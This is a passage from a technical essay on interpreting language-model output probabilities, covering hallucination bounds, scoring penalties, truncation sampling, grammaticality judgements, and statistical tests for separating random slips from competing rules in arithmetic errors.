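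For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge is wrong on all the valid examples, which are half of the total. With one valid text and δ at zero, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

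Training pushes δ towards zero. If δ isn't zero, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by some common factor and then rescaling would lower the average penalty. A network flexible enough to make that adjustment will tend to make it.

Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler estimate for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new.

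A network can work out one sum from the pattern in others, which it can't do with birthdays. If it has learned the pattern, it can accept 125 and reject every other total. Its misjudgement rate is then zero, and the theorem doesn't imply that it must make errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say explicitly that one-off facts lead to unavoidable errors and recurring regularities such as grammar don't. So calibration alone is no reason to expect the network to give 115 a probability of 0.08.

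A network may still represent the pattern badly. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Its next-word prediction depends only on "out of", so it gives the same probabilities in both cases. Any probability it gives to "her" in the first sentence also goes to "her" in the second, where it is wrong, so its average error rate on the pair is at least one half.

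An adder could lack information in the same way. Suppose a network uses only the 6 and the 5 to predict how the answer to 68 + 57 begins. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so its best prediction gives 0.45 to totals beginning with 12 and 0.55 to totals beginning with 11. A network with partial information about the final digits would give totals beginning with 12 a probability between 0.45 and 1, and the 0.08 on 115 could come from the uncertainty that remains.

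This kind of uncertainty should shrink when the model has a better way to reach the answer, and some evidence suggests that it does. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. The comparison is informal and depends on the two models having learned from similar data.

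The theorem assumes error-free training text, so dropped carries in a real corpus would add mistakes on top of the minimum. It also applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system made of a database, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" would never hallucinate. For the same reason, OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), notes that any model giving every text some probability will trivially hallucinate with some probability. These papers add an estimate of how much a model will hallucinate.

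The count of one-off facts does not easily explain invented references. Publications usually appear in many places, such as authors' web pages and other papers' bibliographies, so few should be one-off facts, yet models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the networks represent titles poorly. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any error that the count fails to predict.

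### Scoring and calibration after pretraining

The second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns post-training, which is everything engineers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore beats abstaining however unsure the model is, since even an answer with an 8% chance of being right earns 0.08 points on average. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

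Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, so it should answer only if p is above L/(1 + L). If its answer of 125 has a 90% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.9 with no penalty and 0.6 with a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 9 it is zero, the same as for abstaining.

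Reinforcement learning with such scores affects what 0.08 means, because it moves probability from 115 to 125 whether or not anything has reduced the model's uncertainty. After enough of this training, a probability of 0.001 on 115 might show only that spreading probability across answers led to lower scores. People who rate answers may add to this effect. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings reproduce this preference.

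OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compares the model before and after reinforcement learning, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the comparison. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the base model gave to A, B, C and D matched how often those answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one question format and one model, which is now several generations old. The summary of Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the stronger claim that post-training which penalizes "I don't know" as an error destroys calibration.

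The *Nature* version has newer evidence, though it concerns when models choose to answer, not their output probabilities. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models of late 2025, and stated the scoring in the prompt. The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

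They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The result supports their claim that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it doesn't show how much of the models' overconfidence came from such scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point about the 2025 analysis, which names both a lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but doesn't separate them by experiment.

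Losing calibration isn't always a fault. Kalai and colleagues hold that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated as measured by δ, which compares the model with its training text. A model that answers "I don't know" where people on the internet would have guessed is a worse predictor of internet text, but its answers can still be right 80% of the time when it gives its confidence as 80%. An investigator should therefore check a probability of 0.08 against correct answers if reading it as confidence, or against text if reading it as a prediction. For a model with heavy post-training, it may fail both checks.

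### Smoothing and cutting off the tail

A network also puts probability on continuations that nobody would write. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, proposed treating a model's distribution as a mixture:

P(word) = λ × P_true(word) + (1 − λ) × Q(word)

P_true is the distribution of real text, Q is a smoothing distribution that is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. The training penalty for a word grows without limit as the probability the network assigns it approaches zero, so a network does better by giving every word a little probability.

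If this is right, the decoder can undo the smoothing by removing the least probable words, a procedure called truncation. Hewitt and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, to illustrate the danger of leaving the smoothing in. Once the smoothed model drew a word that the unsmoothed one would have excluded, it was in a context that did not appear in its training data, and its text turned into gibberish.

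The account puts a ceiling on the probability that smoothing alone can give to any one word. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words, smoothing makes up at most 20% of the distribution, and no word gets more than one and a half times an equal share of it. The ceiling is then

1.5 × 0.2 / 50,000 = 0.000006

The 0.08 on 115 is about 13,000 times too large to come from this kind of smoothing, and even the stray answers at 0.01 are far above the limit. The calculation depends on a nearly even spread, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as an idealized assumption. A network might spread its leftover probability mainly over numbers close to the total, which would put more of it on 115. But that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary uncertainty about the sum.

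The "true" distribution is the distribution of text, including text with dropped carries. By Hewitt and colleagues' reasoning, a word whose probability is far above the ceiling must belong to that distribution, so a decoder that recovers the distribution should keep 115. They criticized top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose total probability reaches p, for cutting such words. For example, after "Donald", the small model GPT-2 large gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p at 0.95 removed every other continuation.

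They proposed two alternatives. Epsilon sampling keeps every token above a fixed probability ε. Eta sampling lowers that threshold when many tokens are plausible, and in their tests people found its long documents more plausible than those from earlier methods. Min-p sampling, introduced in 2024, keeps a token if its probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Top-k and top-p remain common. The table applies several of these rules to the hypothetical model.

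| Rule | Setting | Answers to 68 + 57 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p | p = 0.90 | 125 |
| Top-p | p = 0.95 | 125 and 115 |
| Epsilon or eta | ε = 0.0009 | 125, 115 and both stray answers |
| Min-p | one tenth of the top probability | 125 |
| Min-p | one twentieth of the top probability | 125 and 115 |

The settings that remove 115 do so because it is improbable compared with 125, and they would also remove a legitimate alternative with the same probability. Truncation can improve a model's text, but it can't show which of the remaining answers are correct.

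### Grammar as a test case

Linguists face the same difficulty with sentences. Some theories hold that an ideal grammar would give ungrammatical sentences a probability of zero, but no language model does this. Grammatical sentences can also be very improbable. Hardly anyone would have had a reason to say Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", yet English speakers recognize it as grammatical.

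Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give an account of where a sentence's probability comes from. A writer has a message m and tries to put it into words. The variable g is 1 if she does so according to the grammar and 0 if she makes an error. The probability of a string of words s is then

P(s) = sum over all m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

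They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical form, which works only because they count a choice between two phrasings as a choice between two messages. They also assume that the probability of an error, ε, is small and roughly the same for every message.

Nearly all of a grammatical sentence's probability comes from writers who had its message in mind and made no error. Failed attempts at other messages might produce the same sentence, but Hu and colleagues assume that they add little. This gives

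P(grammatical s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

An ungrammatical sentence isn't the error-free form of any message, so all of its probability comes from errors. If K different errors are possible at each step, a particular error has a probability of about ε/K, and two errors together are much less likely than one. The sentence's probability therefore comes mostly from messages whose grammatical form is a single error away. Let A be the total probability of those messages divided by K × P(m), where m is now the message of its grammatical partner. If A is about the same from one pair to another, then

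P(ungrammatical s) ≈ ε × A × P(m)

Both expressions contain P(m), so dividing one by the other cancels it. The resulting ratio, (1 − ε)/(εA), depends on how rare errors are and not on how common the message is. If ε is 0.01 and A is 0.1, the ratio is 990.

| Message | P(m) | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical partner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10^−8 | 9.9 × 10^−9 | 10^−11 | 990 |
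| Rare | 10^−12 | 9.9 × 10^−13 | 10^−15 | 990 |

Within each row, the grammatical sentence is 990 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. But the ungrammatical sentence with the common message is about ten times as probable as the grammatical one with the rare message. The rule has the same effect on both pairs, but ranking all four sentences by raw probability would not reveal it.

Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. The fair comparison for "The moon emerge" is with "The moon emerges". Linguists call two sentences that differ in only one grammatical feature a minimal pair.

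They tested the account on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English and two smaller models for Chinese. If both members of a pair share a message, their log-probabilities should rise and fall together, and the two were strongly correlated. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings were less alike, as measured by a separate program that represents sentences as lists of numbers. In both languages, pairs with a larger gap in log-probability also tended to have a larger gap in people's acceptability ratings. This relation should also weaken as the meanings diverge. It did in English, but the Chinese data, from only 213 pairs, showed no clear pattern.

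They then pooled the English sentences, ignoring the pairs, and measured how well probability separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. They tried the raw log-probability and four versions adjusted for length, word frequency or both. None of the five exceeded 0.75. When the two sentences in each pair were compared directly, the models ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly.

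The direction of this difference fits the derivation, but the difference is smaller than the 990 in the table might suggest. Both figures measure how often the grammatical sentence scores higher, and matching the messages raised that rate by only about five points over the best adjusted score. The models also got about one pair in five wrong. Some of those pairs may match poorly in meaning, and some may involve rules the models hadn't learned, but the derivation doesn't show which.

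Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner, so needing the comparison is already a difference between models and humans. They also argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply convincingly to the threshold argument. If an ungrammatical sentence has a probability of one in a billion, at most a billion sentences can be that probable, because probabilities add up to 1. A language with no limit on sentence length has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so all but a finite number are less probable than the bad one. No threshold could therefore work, even for a model with a flawless grammar. This reply doesn't answer the objection about people's judgements, because people evidently do something other than apply a threshold to probability.

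The same reasoning applies to sums. The famous falsehood "2 + 2 = 5" may well be a more probable string than the true "6,817 + 5,794 = 12,611", which few people have had reason to write. Comparing 125 with 115 after "68 + 57 =" avoids this problem, because the message is nearly the same in both cases. The odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of 125 are evidence of a preference for the correct total. They don't show that a single rule produced that preference, since Hu and colleagues start from one grammar with occasional errors and don't test that against two competing grammars.

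### Likely and correct

The linguist Roni Katzir raises a more basic objection. In a 2023 paper that Hu and colleagues quote, he called the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, develops the criticism. People recognize that some sentences are correct but unlikely, such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". They also recognize that others are likely but incorrect, such as "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", where writers may use the singular verb because "cabinet" is nearby. A language model gives a probability for the next token, but on this view it gives nothing that corresponds to the judgement that a likely word is wrong.

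Ziv and colleagues connect this with the distinction between competence and performance. People do better with the sentence about the mouse when they have more time or can write it down, which suggests that they know the rule but run short of memory. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or memory would change a model's behaviour on such sentences. This is too strong as a claim about all models, because Huginn-0125 corrected its preference about the glow sticks and the jars after repeating its processing more times. But that result comes from a test of meaning in one experimental model, and it doesn't establish that the same would happen with grammar.

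They still use minimal pairs in their own experiments where likelihood and acceptability mostly agree. They count a model as successful if it gives the grammatical word even a slightly higher probability, a standard they call extremely lenient. Even a strong preference, they say, might reflect a flawed approximation of the rule. They don't think asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical avoids the problem, because its answer is again a distribution over tokens, this time "yes" and "no".

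Hu and colleagues agree that probability and grammaticality are different, but they claim that an investigator can learn about grammaticality from probability if she controls for the message. That can be true even if nothing in the network distinguishes correct from likely, because the person who chose the pairs and labelled one member of each as grammatical may have supplied the distinction.

Their own formula shows where the two views differ. The ratio (1 − ε)/(εA) favours the grammatical sentence as long as errors are rare. If most writers made a particular mistake, so that ε was 0.6 for that construction, and nearly all the errors took the same form, the incorrect sentence would be more probable than the correct one. A model that predicted text perfectly would then give the incorrect sentence the higher probability. The same would happen with a sum that most people got wrong. To show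 that a model separates correct from likely, an investigator would need cases in which the common answer is wrong and the model still treats it as wrong. Ziv and colleagues allow that research on the inner workings of networks may eventually find a notion of correctness there, though they think it unclear whether current models have one.

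## Separating slips from competing rules by repeated and linked answers

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the hypothetical model's only mistake is leaving out a carry. On any sum with a single carry, it gives the correct total 90% of the time and the total without the carry 10% of the time. If these mistakes are slips, the model always uses ordinary addition but drops each carry with a probability of 0.10. If they come from a mixture of rules, the model uses ordinary addition in 90% of texts and ignores carries in the other 10%.

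An investigator asks a model for 68 + 57 in 1,000 fresh calls, in which it sees no earlier questions or answers. Both explanations predict about 900 answers of 125 and 100 of 115. Under both, the calls are also independent, so the order of the answers can't distinguish the explanations. Another million calls would give a more precise estimate of the 10% rate of 115, but they wouldn't help distinguish the explanations either.

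### Ten sums in one text

Independent slips and competing rules predict different results when one text contains several answers. Suppose an investigator puts ten sums with one carry each into a single prompt and the model answers them in order. If slips are independent and each answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If the model instead chooses one rule per text, and chooses ordinary addition with probability 0.9, the chance is 0.90, because a text that starts with ordinary addition continues with it.

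| Result for ten sums in one text | Independent slips | One rule per text |
|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Exactly one dropped carry | 0.39 | 0 |
| Two to nine dropped carries | 0.26 | 0 |
| Ten dropped carries | 10^−10 | 0.10 |
| Second carry dropped, given that the first was | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Average number of dropped carries | 1 | 1 |

Both columns have the same average, so an accuracy score would not show the difference. The investigator has to record which errors occurred together.

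The length of the list matters too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps at which a model's chance of a perfect run falls to s, if it gets each step right independently with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model gets each sum right with probability 0.9 and its slips are independent, the chance of a list with no mistakes falls to 0.5 at about 6.6 sums, so the model would make at least one mistake in just over half of lists of seven. A model that applied one rule throughout each text, and the correct rule in 90% of texts, would make no mistakes in that 90%, however long the texts were.

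These figures assume that the ten sums are equally hard, that slips are independent, and that the model keeps to one rule throughout each text and applies it perfectly. Real results would be less tidy, because a model that used one rule per text could also slip occasionally and drop a single carry. One such text therefore wouldn't refute the mixture. Twenty texts would still usually be enough to separate the pure cases, with about seven perfect texts expected from slips alone and about eighteen from one rule per text.

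### Errors that follow errors

The test has a serious weakness because, when the model answers the second sum, its first answer is already part of the text it is continuing. A text that contains 68 + 57 = 115 looks like the work of someone who forgets to carry, and a model trained to predict text may continue it with the same error. The second carry would then fail because of the first answer, even if that answer was a slip.

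This problem is unavoidable if each answer is a single token and the model writes no working. Only the decoder's draw for the first sum varies from text to text, and that draw affects the second answer only through the text it produces. So if the model always drops the carry in both sums or in neither, the investigator can conclude that the first answer determines how the model continues, but not that a carry-free rule produced the first 115. It makes more sense to say that the model chooses a rule if it writes its working first.

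Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors affect later answers. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add the word's value to a running total. They scored each update separately, so a wrong total in one turn didn't automatically make the next turn wrong. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on.

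To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible to these errors, but the errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

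The result means that slips need not be independent within a text. A model with no competing rule might drop 10% of carries after correct answers and 20% after a mistake. But Sinha and colleagues counted any incorrect update as an error, so their result shows that mistakes make further mistakes more likely, but not whether the model repeats the same mistake.

An investigator can also plant errors in the linked sums. For example, she can write 115 into the text as the answer to 68 + 57, then ask for 19 + 19, which requires a carry, and 42 + 57, which doesn't.

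| Effect of the planted 115 | 19 + 19 | 42 + 57 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 in about 10% of texts | 99 |
| General decline in accuracy | 28 and other wrong totals both more common | Wrong totals more common |
| Continues the carry-free pattern | 28 much more common | 99 |

The last pattern would show that a worked example is enough to make the model add without carrying, but not that the model uses the same procedure when it produces 115 in a fresh call.

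### Two carries in one answer

Putting two carries into one short answer avoids the problem of visible errors. The sum 268 + 157 has a carry from the units to the tens and another from the tens to the hundreds. Its total, 425, is a single token in GPT-5's vocabulary, so a model that writes no working has no written result from one carry to use when it handles the other. Dropping only the first carry gives 415, dropping only the second gives 325, and dropping both gives 315.

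| Answer to 268 + 157 | Independent slips | Mixture of two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 425 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 415 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 325 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 315 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the errors are slips, about 180 of 1,000 fresh calls should return an answer with exactly one dropped carry, whereas a mixture of competing rules should produce no such answers. An investigator with access to the output probabilities could tell the two explanations apart from a single distribution, but not from the one for 68 + 57, because that sum gives the model only one opportunity to drop a carry.

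Bie and colleagues found that carry failures look largely independent, which favours slips over a competing rule for the models they tested. A positive result for 315 would be harder to interpret, because something inside the network could disturb both carries at once without being a second rule. For example, a weak internal signal for "there is a carry" might feed both columns.

### Errors that belong to particular sums

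A model may also use different rules for different kinds of sums. Suppose it always drops the carry when the units digits add up to exactly 10, answering 70 to 46 + 34, and never drops it otherwise. If one in ten of the investigator's sums is like this, the overall accuracy is again 90%.

The linked test fails to expose this pattern if she chooses the sums at random. Ten random sums have a 0.35 chance of including none that trigger the error, and a dropped carry on one sum doesn't help predict whether the next will be wrong. Independent slips would give the same chance of ten correct answers and the same lack of correlation between sums. Repeating the same sum in a fresh call exposes the pattern, because 46 + 34 will come out as 70 every time.

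| Measurement | Independent slips | One rule per text | Rule depends on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all sums | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same sum wrong in two fresh calls | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Ten random sums in one text all correct | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Second carry dropped after a first in the same text | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

No single row separates all three columns, so the investigator needs both repeated and linked answers. Access to the probabilities would make the repetition unnecessary.

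### Matching wrong answers to faulty procedures

*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, published by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton in 1978, describes a way to infer the faulty procedure behind a pupil's wrong answers. It represents a skill such as subtraction as a network of smaller procedures. Replacing one of these with a faulty version, called a bug, creates a new procedure that gives a definite answer to every problem. The diagnosis is the faulty procedure whose answers match the pupil's, including the ones she gets right.

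The table applies the idea to four sums.

| Sum | Ordinary addition | Ignores carries | Always carries 1 into the tens | Always ten too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 115 | 125 | 115 |
| 19 + 19 | 38 | 28 | 38 | 28 |
| 42 + 57 | 99 | 99 | 109 | 89 |
| 268 + 157 | 425 | 315 | 425 | 415 |

The answers 115 and 28 fit two different faults. The third sum distinguishes between them, even though it has no carry and a pupil who ignores carries gets it right. A good set of test problems therefore includes some on which the suspected fault doesn't change the answer.

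Slips also produce a recognizable pattern of wrong answers. If they come from noise in the estimate of a carry, as Wen and colleagues propose, and the noise is symmetric, 135 should be about as common as 115. In the original hypothetical distribution, 115 is at least eight times as likely as any other wrong answer, which counts against symmetric noise. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a network may have learned that adding two numbers never produces a carry of 2, which 135 would require.

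Brandom's difficulty also applies to this method, because an investigator who can invent faulty procedures without limit can fit one to any list of wrong answers. The investigator can guard against this by fixing the procedure first and then testing it on new sums. The method works best when a pupil makes the same error consistently. If a model uses the carry-free procedure in only one text in ten, most of its answers will match ordinary addition and the rest will look like carelessness unless the investigator examines each text separately.

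### True preferences and response errors

Psychologists who study choice have developed a method for this less reliable case. Someone who chooses gamble A over B, B over C, and then C over A has violated a principle called transitivity. She may have circular preferences, or she may have misread one of the problems. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, defends a family of models that separate these possibilities. In these models, a person has a true preference on each occasion, which may differ between occasions, and some probability of giving a response that doesn't match it.

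Applied to addition, the true preference becomes the rule in force in a text. Let t be the chance that this rule is ordinary addition and not the carry-free rule. Let e be the chance, for each answer, that the model gives the other rule's total by mistake. If the model answers two sums with one carry each in the same text, then

both correct: t(1 − e)² + (1 − t)e²

both without the carry: te² + (1 − t)(1 − e)²

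one of each: 2e(1 − e)

The last expression doesn't contain t. The two answers share a rule, so they can differ only if exactly one of them is an error, and the rate of disagreement therefore measures e. The overall accuracy then gives t:

t = (accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose accuracy is 90%. If the two answers disagree in 18% of texts, e is 0.10 and t is 1, so all the mistakes are slips. If they disagree in 3.92% of texts, e is 0.02 and t is about 0.92, so the carry-free rule is in force in about 8% of texts. If they never disagree, there are no slips.

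Answers in these models are correlated even though errors are independent. If the first answer dropped its carry, the carry-free rule is more likely to be in force, so the second answer is more likely to drop its carry too. The title of Birnbaum's paper refers to this violation of independence. He criticized tests that use only the proportion of times people choose each option, because those proportions don't record which choices occurred together.

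In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the methods that Birnbaum had criticized. They objected that his tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates and did not replicate within individual participants. According to Birnbaum, they conceded that methods based on proportions alone give the wrong diagnosis for some of his hypothetical examples. The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody can reset a person between questions. An investigator can reset a model by starting a fresh call, and the decoder's draws in separate calls are independent by design. The dispute would return for answers within one text, where independence is in doubt, but there the investigator can edit the earlier answers that the model sees, which she cannot do with a participant's memory.

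Later versions of the method fit language models more closely. *The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020) analyses one person's repeated answers to estimate how often she truly holds a given set of preferences. Sampling one language model many times is similar. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) lets the true preferences drift over time while random errors continue, which would correspond to a language model that changes its rule partway through a text.

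A simple kind of drift shows what to look for. Suppose that before each new sum there is a 20% chance that the model chooses its rule afresh, with the usual odds of 9 to 1 for addition. After one dropped carry, the chance of another d sums later is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^d

After one mistake, the probability of another is 0.82 on the next sum, about 0.39 on the fifth and about 0.20 on the tenth. If slips were independent, it would be 0.10 at every distance. A gradual decline like this would suggest that a rule stays in use for several sums, although the influence of a visible mistake might fade in a similar way.

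A statistical model with more error terms needs more repeated answers. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) used two error terms per problem and had 220 people judge each problem four times. With two error terms, an investigator could suppose that a language model slips more often when it carries than when it doesn't. Two answers per text would then be too few, because they provide only two figures, accuracy and disagreement, for estimating three unknowns.

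### Variance and longer reasoning

Most studies of language models don't use linked answers. They ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard statistical formula to divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

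error-incoherence = total variance / total error

where the totals run over all the questions in a test.

In a simple version of the calculation, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. A model that gives the correct answer, 125, in 90% of samples has an average score of 0.9 and an error of 0.10. The bias² is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and the variance is 0.09, so variance makes up 90% of the error. The model that answers 28 to 19 + 19 and is right 3% of the time has an error of 0.97, and variance makes up 3% of that error.

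For a single question, variance's share of the total error always equals the accuracy in the simple version, so it adds no information, but over many questions it does. If the model drops the carry 10% of the time on every sum, variance makes up 90% of the total error. If it always fails on one sum in ten and never on the rest, variance makes up none of it. Pooled accuracy is 90% in both cases, so the variance share can reveal a rule that depends on the sum when pooled accuracy can't.

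Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about how an AI system should behave. The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question. Their main measure compares the probabilities a model states for the answer options with the correct answer, and they report that squared error and right-or-wrong scoring gave similar results.

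Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could have explained this, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the samples for each science question were also split at their median length. Variance made up much more of the error in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced variance's share for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect of model size depended on difficulty. As the Qwen3 models grew, variance's share fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed constant or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

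They take the results as evidence that capable systems will tend to fail through inconsistency rather than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. That conclusion is reasonable for any one fixed goal, but variance alone is not evidence of slips. The variance of 0.09 for 68 + 57 is the same whether carries fail at random or the model ignores all carries in one call out of ten. In the second case, the model follows one rule throughout each text, and all the variance comes from differences between texts.

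The increase with length also fits both explanations. Longer reasoning has more steps at which the model could make a random mistake, and more early choices that could commit the rest of the text to a different method. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism. For the science and general-knowledge questions, each sample also had a different random set of worked examples in its prompt, so some of the variance may come from the prompt rather than the random sampling of tokens. An investigator could sort the texts by method and measure the variance within each group. If it nearly disappeared, the model would be switching between methods that it applied consistently.

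### Clustered wrong answers and voting

One proposed way to reduce variance is to combine several answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. A related method is majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts. Voting is more likely to help when the wrong answers differ from one another than when they agree.

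Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, found that a model's wrong answers to a question are often the same. They took 20 samples per question on two hard multiple-choice tests and looked at the questions where the vote was wrong. The wrong samples were more concentrated on one option than they would have been if spread evenly, and on many questions they were all the same. Concentration was higher in larger models and in models designed for reasoning.

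The way they chose the questions exaggerates this. A wrong answer wins a vote more easily when the wrong votes coincide, so a set of failed votes will contain unusually concentrated errors. The multiple-choice format may contribute too, because the people who write such tests often include one especially tempting option. But the concentration has real consequences wherever it does occur. If p is the chance of a correct vote and k is the share of wrong votes that go to the commonest wrong answer, the correct answer's expected lead is

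margin = p − k(1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.4, so a single answer is usually wrong. If k is 0.5, the most common wrong answer gets 30% of the votes and the margin is +0.10. If k is 0.8, it gets 48% and the margin is −0.08. The table gives the approximate chances that the correct answer gets the most votes.

| Number of votes | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

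Shen and Yao prove the general result that adding independent votes makes the correct answer increasingly likely to win if the margin is positive and increasingly likely to lose if it is negative. Extra samples from the same model at the same temperature never change the sign of the margin, because voting can only find the answer that is already most probable.

Clustering of wrong answers does not by itself show that a rival rule is at work, because random errors scatter only if there are many ways to go wrong. In the original hypothetical distribution, wrong answers have a total probability of 0.10 and 115 has 0.08 of it, so k is 0.8. A carry that fails at random always produces 115 here, just as the carry-free rule does, so this high concentration is evidence against wild guessing but not against slips.

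To look for errors that persist when a model has more time, Shen and Yao also had Qwen3-8B answer questions directly and then again after reasoning. The model repeated 62% of its initially wrong answers on a test of reasoning about stories, compared with 26% on a broad test of academic knowledge. Some repetition would occur by chance, especially on questions with few options, but an error that persists after reasoning is harder to explain as a momentary slip. A useful further test would be whether the reasoning reaches the error in the same way each time.

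Consulting other models may help catch errors that repeated samples from one model share. On 26 questions that required combining facts from several documents, and on which Qwen3-8B had changed its answer while reasoning, a panel of three different models chose correctly for 54%, compared with 19% for three new samples of Qwen3-8B. This suggests that some errors are specific to one model. But the sample is small, and two of the outside models may have been better at the questions.

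### A million moves without an error

Voting works well when the margin is large at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 2^20 − 1 (1,048,575) moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

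They made a separate call for each move, using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call included the positions of the disks, the previous move and a written strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The model replied with the next move and the resulting positions. The system discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one reply was three votes ahead of every other.

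If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the chance that the correct answer is first to lead by d votes is

p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)

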